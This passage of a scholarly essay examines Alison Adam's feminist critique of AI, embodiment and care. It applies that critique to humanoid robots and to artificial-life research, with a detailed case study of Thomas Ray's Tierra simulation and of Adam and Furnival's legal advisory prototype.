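The argument gives Adam only limited support. A bacterium maintains itself and can die, so it would count as embodied, but it has no culture or gender. Beaulieu and Kriegman describe a living body, not the lived body of the phenomenologists or the social body in Adam's complaint. They come closer to her when they observe that people do the work of keeping robots going. Madeleine's carers also did a great deal for her, but she learned to talk through their company, while a robot learns nothing from having its motor replaced.

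### Humanoids that learn from people

By 2025 companies were training humanoid robots with large neural networks. The American firm Figure introduced a system called Helix in February of that year. A large network interprets the camera images and a spoken or typed request several times a second. A smaller, faster network uses that interpretation to send two hundred commands a second to the robot's upper body. Figure trained both networks on about five hundred hours of recordings of people operating robots by remote control. The fast and slow parts look a little like Brooks's layers, but Helix relies on the central interpretation he wanted to abolish.

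In a September 2025 essay, "Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity", Brooks criticised Figure and Tesla for using videos of people doing ordinary tasks to train humanoid robots, because a video doesn't record what the hands feel. A human hand has about seventeen thousand sensors for light touch. He described an experiment in which a person with numbed fingertips took about four times as long as usual to light a match. He argued that neural networks had succeeded with speech and images partly because engineers already knew how to capture sound and light well, whereas they had no comparable tradition for touch.

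He objects to only one source of data, so his argument does not rule out dexterous robots. Engineers could build better touch sensors, or robots could practise until they found movements that rely less on touch. But if he is right, the body matters because some of the information in a skill reaches people only through their skin, which is a more ordinary reason than the phenomenologists gave.

These robots raise again Adam's question about know-how, which she doubted any language could fully capture. Figure's engineers recorded bodies in action instead of trying to put know-how into language. Brooks replies that a recording, like a sentence, can leave out part of a skill.

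They also reopen her question about who S is, since a robot that learns to load a dishwasher learns it from particular people in particular kitchens. Some robots may also need people's help after they are sold. When the company 1X began taking orders for its $20,000 household robot NEO in October 2025, it planned to have remote employees guide the robot, with the owner's permission, through chores it had not yet learned. A person would still be doing those chores, but remotely.

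## Artificial life and the missing work of care

Brooks thought intelligence required a body in the real world. Christopher Langton, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, thought life required neither flesh nor hardware of its own. In September 1987 he brought 160 researchers to Los Alamos for the first workshop on artificial life, or A-Life. Adam found more to like in this field than in symbolic AI, but she thought its creatures, unlike human beings, had nobody to bring them up.

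### Life as organisation

The following spring, Langton argued in *Whole Earth Review* that life is a property of the organisation of matter, not of matter itself. A cell is alive because of how its molecules interact, though no single molecule is alive. If an engineer could replace each molecule with something that played the same part, the result ought to be alive too. Langton concluded that researchers could separate life from its chemistry and recreate it inside a computer.

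In his bottom-up method, the programmer writes simple rules for many small parts and no rule for the whole. Craig Reynolds did this with his "boids", a simulated flock on show at the workshop. Each boid was programmed to avoid obstacles and to stay close to its neighbours without hitting them. When the flock met a pillar, it divided and flew round both sides, although Reynolds had written no instruction for that.

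Langton's inference depends on what counts as playing the same part. A molecule in a cell helps the cell to feed and repair itself, whereas a boid's rules reproduce only the look of a flock. The workshop had no strict test for the difference. Langton reported that the participants' standard amounted to "I'll recognize life when I see it", which favours whatever looks good on a screen. He did recognise a related weakness in most of the models, whose environments were very simple and had responses fixed in advance.

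The literary scholar Katherine Hayles, in *Narratives of Artificial Life*, points out that Langton comes close to defining life so that programs qualify and then announcing that they do. She thinks the definition persuades people because it repeats a habit, as old as Plato, of ranking form above matter. This resembles Adam's claim that philosophers ranked mind above body. Such an old habit may explain why some researchers found Langton's idea obvious before anyone had much evidence for it, though he might still be right that organisation is what matters.

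### Tierra

Thomas Ray, a biologist at the University of Delaware, told Hayles that he was frustrated with the slow pace of natural evolution and wanted to speed it up. His program, Tierra, illustrates what Adam criticised, though the example does not come from her chapter.

Ray (1991) explains the design in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*. Tierra sets aside enough memory for 60,000 instructions and starts with a single program of 80 instructions, which Ray called the ancestor. The ancestor finds the markers at its own beginning and end and subtracts one position from the other to get its length. It then reserves a block of memory of that size and copies itself there, one instruction at a time. Each copy does the same. The programs take short turns on the processor. When the memory is about 80 per cent full, a routine called the reaper starts deleting programs, tending to pick old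 ones and those that have made many errors. Ray told the University of Delaware's *Messenger* that without the reaper there would be no room for anything new to be born.

The ancestor takes 839 steps to make its first copy and 813 to make each later one. Ray reports that the memory fills up after about 400,000 steps, when it holds about 375 complete programs. The 374 births account for slightly over 300,000 of those steps, and 375 programs of 80 instructions take up only half the memory. The figures are consistent because copies still in progress can account for the remaining steps and the rest of the occupied space.

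Evolution needs errors, so Tierra alters roughly one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, as well as occasional bits elsewhere in memory. One single-bit change makes the marker for the copying routine look like the marker for the end of the program. The program then measures itself as 45 instructions long and produces an offspring of that length, which lacks the copying routine and cannot reproduce alone. But Tierra prevents programs only from overwriting one another, not from running one another's code, so the offspring can use a neighbour's copying routine. Ray called it a parasite. Parasites typically appeared within the first few million steps, which would have taken his laptop less than half an hour.

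Copying takes about ten steps per instruction, so a parasite, being shorter, should finish in little more than half the time the ancestor needs. This gives short programs an advantage if every program gets an equal turn on the processor, but the advantage disappears if turns are proportional to length. Ray could choose either setting, so although he didn't design the parasites, he did decide how much programs gained from being short.

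Longer runs produced programs that resisted the parasites, and then "hyper-parasites" that exploited the parasites. When a parasite borrows a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the hyper-parasite keeps control and uses the parasite's processor time to copy itself. After hyper-parasites had driven the parasites to extinction, Ray found programs that could reproduce only in groups, by using one another's code, and later found cheats that took advantage of the groups. Tierra's programs therefore evolved to cooperate as well as compete.

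But the programs in Tierra don't grow up, because each has all its code from the start. When a program divides, Ray called the two that result "mother" and "daughter", as biologists do with cells. After the division, the mother can no longer write to the daughter's memory and immediately starts another copy. The closest thing to care is the protected block of memory in which the mother assembles the daughter. This arrangement ends at birth, whereas a human infant needs most of its care after birth.

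Hayles is interested in how researchers turned all this into a story. Tierra's actual output was a set of bar graphs showing how many programs of each length were in memory. In a video made to publicise the Santa Fe Institute, a centre of A-Life research, an artist showed the programs as ant-like creatures and the reaper as a death's head. Hayles acknowledges that Ray intended the parallel with biology, so his terms help explain the design. Some explain more than others. Ray could test whether the short program was a "parasite" by putting it in a memory without hosts, where it failed to reproduce. Calling a program a "mother" means only that it copied itself, and readers supply anything else the word suggests.

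### Evolution without upbringing

*Cyberfeminism and Artificial Life* (2003), by the media scholar Sarah Kember, summarises Adam's criticism of situated robotics and artificial life (A-Life). According to Kember, Adam treated situated robotics as partly belonging to A-Life and argued that both dealt much better with the physical side of embodiment than with the cultural side. Adam thought A-Life was mainly concerned with evolution in a purely biological sense, and that researchers who applied this to human beings were doing sociobiology by computer.

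Sociobiologists explain social behaviour as a product of natural selection. A typical argument is that a female mammal must invest more in each of her young than a male does, so selection has made females more inclined to look after them. Applying this argument to people makes a division of labour look like women's nature. Adam objected that A-Life had adopted this fixed view of human nature, and of women's nature in particular, and made culture secondary to biology. She saw no place in its worlds for passion, love or emotion. The student critique *Weaknesses on Adams analysis of AI* cites pages 155 and 180 of her book for the further complaint that A-Life's robots show no care for bodies and no parenthood.

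In this way, a field devoted to living things could return to the disembodied knower. Newell and Simon's problem solvers worked alone, as if nobody had ever taught them to speak. A Tierran program really has had no upbringing, and it has no body because it consists only of code. If a researcher then adds care as a reproductive strategy of females, the model becomes gendered in the way Adam feared.

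Tierra supports the first part of her complaint better than the second. Its programs have no sexes, so they cannot contain a view of women's nature. Ray also compared them to self-replicating molecules, and a model of molecules doesn't need to include childcare. The charge of sociobiology begins to apply when researchers model human societies. Adam distinguished weak A-Life, whose models might help biologists understand how life evolved, from strong A-Life, whose supporters regard the programs as alive. The anthropologist Stefan Helmreich, who interviewed Langton and Ray at the Santa Fe Institute, found support for a broader version of her charge, concluding that researchers' everyday ideas about sex, kinship and markets shaped the worlds they programmed.

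Not everyone in the field thought like Langton. In *Artificial Life*, Risan (1997) describes eight months he spent as an anthropologist with A-Life researchers at the University of Sussex in 1994. At one seminar, a defender of traditional AI claimed that human beings are scaled-down scientists and that even small children at play make logical inductions. An A-Life researcher answered that this was a religious idea of man as the supreme creature. He argued that cognition depends on an animal's body and how it interacts with its environment, and that reasoning is one part of a much larger phenomenon.

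The Sussex researchers had therefore already given up much of the rationalist picture. Inman Harvey, one of the group's roboticists, wrote in a foreword to Risan's study that scientists cannot observe life from outside like gods, because how they understand is bound up with what they study. Adam would agree, but she would also ask who the scientists were, whereas Harvey was thinking of them as living creatures among others, from bacteria to trees. A researcher can believe that cognition is embodied and still have a solitary animal in mind, so Adam's objection about upbringing still applies even where her charge of sociobiology seems too sweeping.

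### How the body went missing, and why

Adam's later article *Gender / Body / Machine* (2002) is also mainly about A-Life. In it she separates how theories of knowledge left out the body from why they did. She thinks anthropological phenomenology and category theory (here the study of how people sort things into kinds, not the branch of mathematics) explain well how the body was left out.

George Lakoff and Mark Johnson, whom Adam and Furnival cited in 1995, argued that people build abstract concepts out of bodily experience. For example, we say that prices go up because we have seen piles get higher as somebody adds to them. A philosopher who treats concepts as labels for categories that exist independently of any body will miss this. But this describes the mistake without explaining why so many philosophers made it.

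Adam thinks feminist epistemology explains philosophers' neglect of the body more convincingly, through the links between women, knowledge and the body. If philosophers thought of bodies as women's business, they had a reason to consider the body unworthy of a place in a theory of knowledge. Rose's work on caring suggests a practical reason as well, since a man can more easily think of himself as a mind when someone else makes his meals and looks after his children.

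This is a claim about causes, and any particular program has simpler explanations. Ray wanted evolution to go faster, and software reproduces faster than animals. He originally wrote the ancestor to help him debug the simulator and gave it no abilities beyond copying itself. Those reasons are enough to explain why Tierra's organisms have no bodies or childhoods.

The feminist explanation is more convincing for the field as a whole, because A-Life researchers could choose which aspects of life to imitate. Peter Broadwell brought simulated fish to the 1987 workshop. As *Whole Earth Review* described them, they ate one another, grew, mated and died, but nobody seems to have expected them to look after their young. That may be only because eating is easier to program than parenting.

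Better evidence would come from comparing fields. Kember cites a survey by the historian Londa Schiebinger, who found that feminists had influenced primatology much more than physics or mathematics. Adam's explanation would lead us to expect this if attention to gender changes what researchers notice. But primatologists study animals that have sexes and mothers, so they had more to reconsider.

### Does stressing care tie women to it?

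According to the student critique, Adam's call for care reinforces the idea that women are natural nurturers. That would be an embarrassing mistake, since she accuses sociobiologists of doing the same thing.

Adam and Furnival's discussion of sex discrimination law suggests a reply. They argue that the law offered women two choices. Women could ask for special treatment because of traits that only women have, or they could ask for the same treatment as men, on terms that suited men's lives. Both choices take men as the norm. Adam could say something similar about care. Calling care women's nature treats it as a special female trait, while researchers who model human beings whom nobody raised take as their norm a man who does not notice who raised him.

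Adam can avoid both by starting with the people who receive care. Everyone began life as dependent as Baier described. Apart from pregnancy and breastfeeding, custom and law largely decide who does the caring. This reply makes her case less distinctively feminist, because a model that leaves out care then leaves out everyone who provides it, not only women.

Adam criticised social constructivists, who explain knowledge by social circumstances, for keeping their distance from messy bodies. But she also wanted an account of embodiment that avoided essentialism, the belief that women have a fixed nature. Kember argues that Adam can get one only by putting people's social situation ahead of their physical one, and that this distances her from messy bodies too.

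Kember is right that Adam needs some biology. The argument about care depends on the physical fact that newborns are helpless. But this fact about infants doesn't determine who should feed them, so Adam can accept it without accepting a female nature. She would only have to stop treating biological explanation as a threat in itself.

Kember wants feminists to go further and work with the field. She notes that some of the fiercest critics of sociobiology are biologists, which gives feminists allies inside the science. She values Adam's early warnings but finds Adam too much of an outsider. She also thinks it is time to answer Adam's claim that A-Life's worlds have no room for love, because of research on artificial societies and A-Life's spread into films and computer games. Gajjala's review, *Sarah Kember (2003) Cyberfeminism and Artificial Life*, quotes Kember's call for "a strategic investment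 in dialogue rather than dismissal".

Gajjala admires the book but asks who would take part in this dialogue. She mentions the young women who make computer chips in factories on the border and rural women in South Africa and India. A-Life programs run on computer chips, so a conversation about artificial life that excludes the people who make them leaves out some of the work that sustains it. Adam made much the same complaint when she asked whose knowledge AI systems ignored.

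### What would satisfy Adam?

A programmer could easily put something like care into Tierra. For instance, newborn programs might be incomplete and survive only if an older program finished them. If helpful families left more descendants, helping would spread. This would probably not satisfy Adam, because it would explain care by its contribution to reproduction, as a sociobiologist would. The student critic reports that Adam suggested robots that nurture others and fall in love, and finds the idea senseless. Even if engineers could build them, such robots would not address Adam's complaint that designers overlook the people who do the caring now.

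Adam's own projects had a different purpose. The critique quotes her as saying that feminists were "not trying to build an alternative successor AI". It underrates her in concluding that she could offer only awareness of the problem. Keyes and Creel credit her with constructive proposals, and the advisory system on sex discrimination law got as far as a working prototype.

Furnival built the system in the programming language Prolog for her master's dissertation, finished in 1993. She and Adam imagined people using it in public libraries, job centres and Citizens Advice Bureaux, which give the British public free advice. The bureaux had more enquiries than they could handle, and the Equal Opportunities Commission had only four regional offices. A user with no legal training would enter what had happened to her, and the system would relate it to the law. She might learn that what a colleague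 called harmless flirtation could count as sexual harassment. Adam and Furnival hoped this would give confidence to women who doubted their complaints, though they did not want to encourage hopeless cases.

Adam's concession about her feminist projects, which Pinto's essay reports, certainly applies to the adviser. It has no body and no experience of harassment. Its designers responded by limiting what it had to do. Collins and two colleagues had argued that an expert system is useful only to someone who shares the expert's background and can supply what the system lacks. Adam and Furnival wanted to serve people without that background, so they accepted that the system could give only limited help and should then refer the user to a human expert. The program doesn't have to imitate a body or an upbringing, because the user and the expert have both.

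If Adam could approve of such a system, she did not require every machine to have a body or a childhood. As with Cyc, much depends on what the designer claims. A biologist who uses Tierra to study parasites can leave out upbringing, but someone who offers a program as a model of human society has to explain how the people in it grew up.

Langton recognised that those who call the programs alive take on a different obligation. He asked how anyone could justify creating life in a computer and then pulling the plug, and whether a living process would have a right to exist. These questions bring care into A-Life because they concern what makers owe their creatures, even when the creatures do not care for one another.

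Adam and Furnival had a more modest aim, but they did not have the time or money to test the adviser on a wider group of people. It is therefore unknown whether the adviser would have given anyone the confidence to bring a case.
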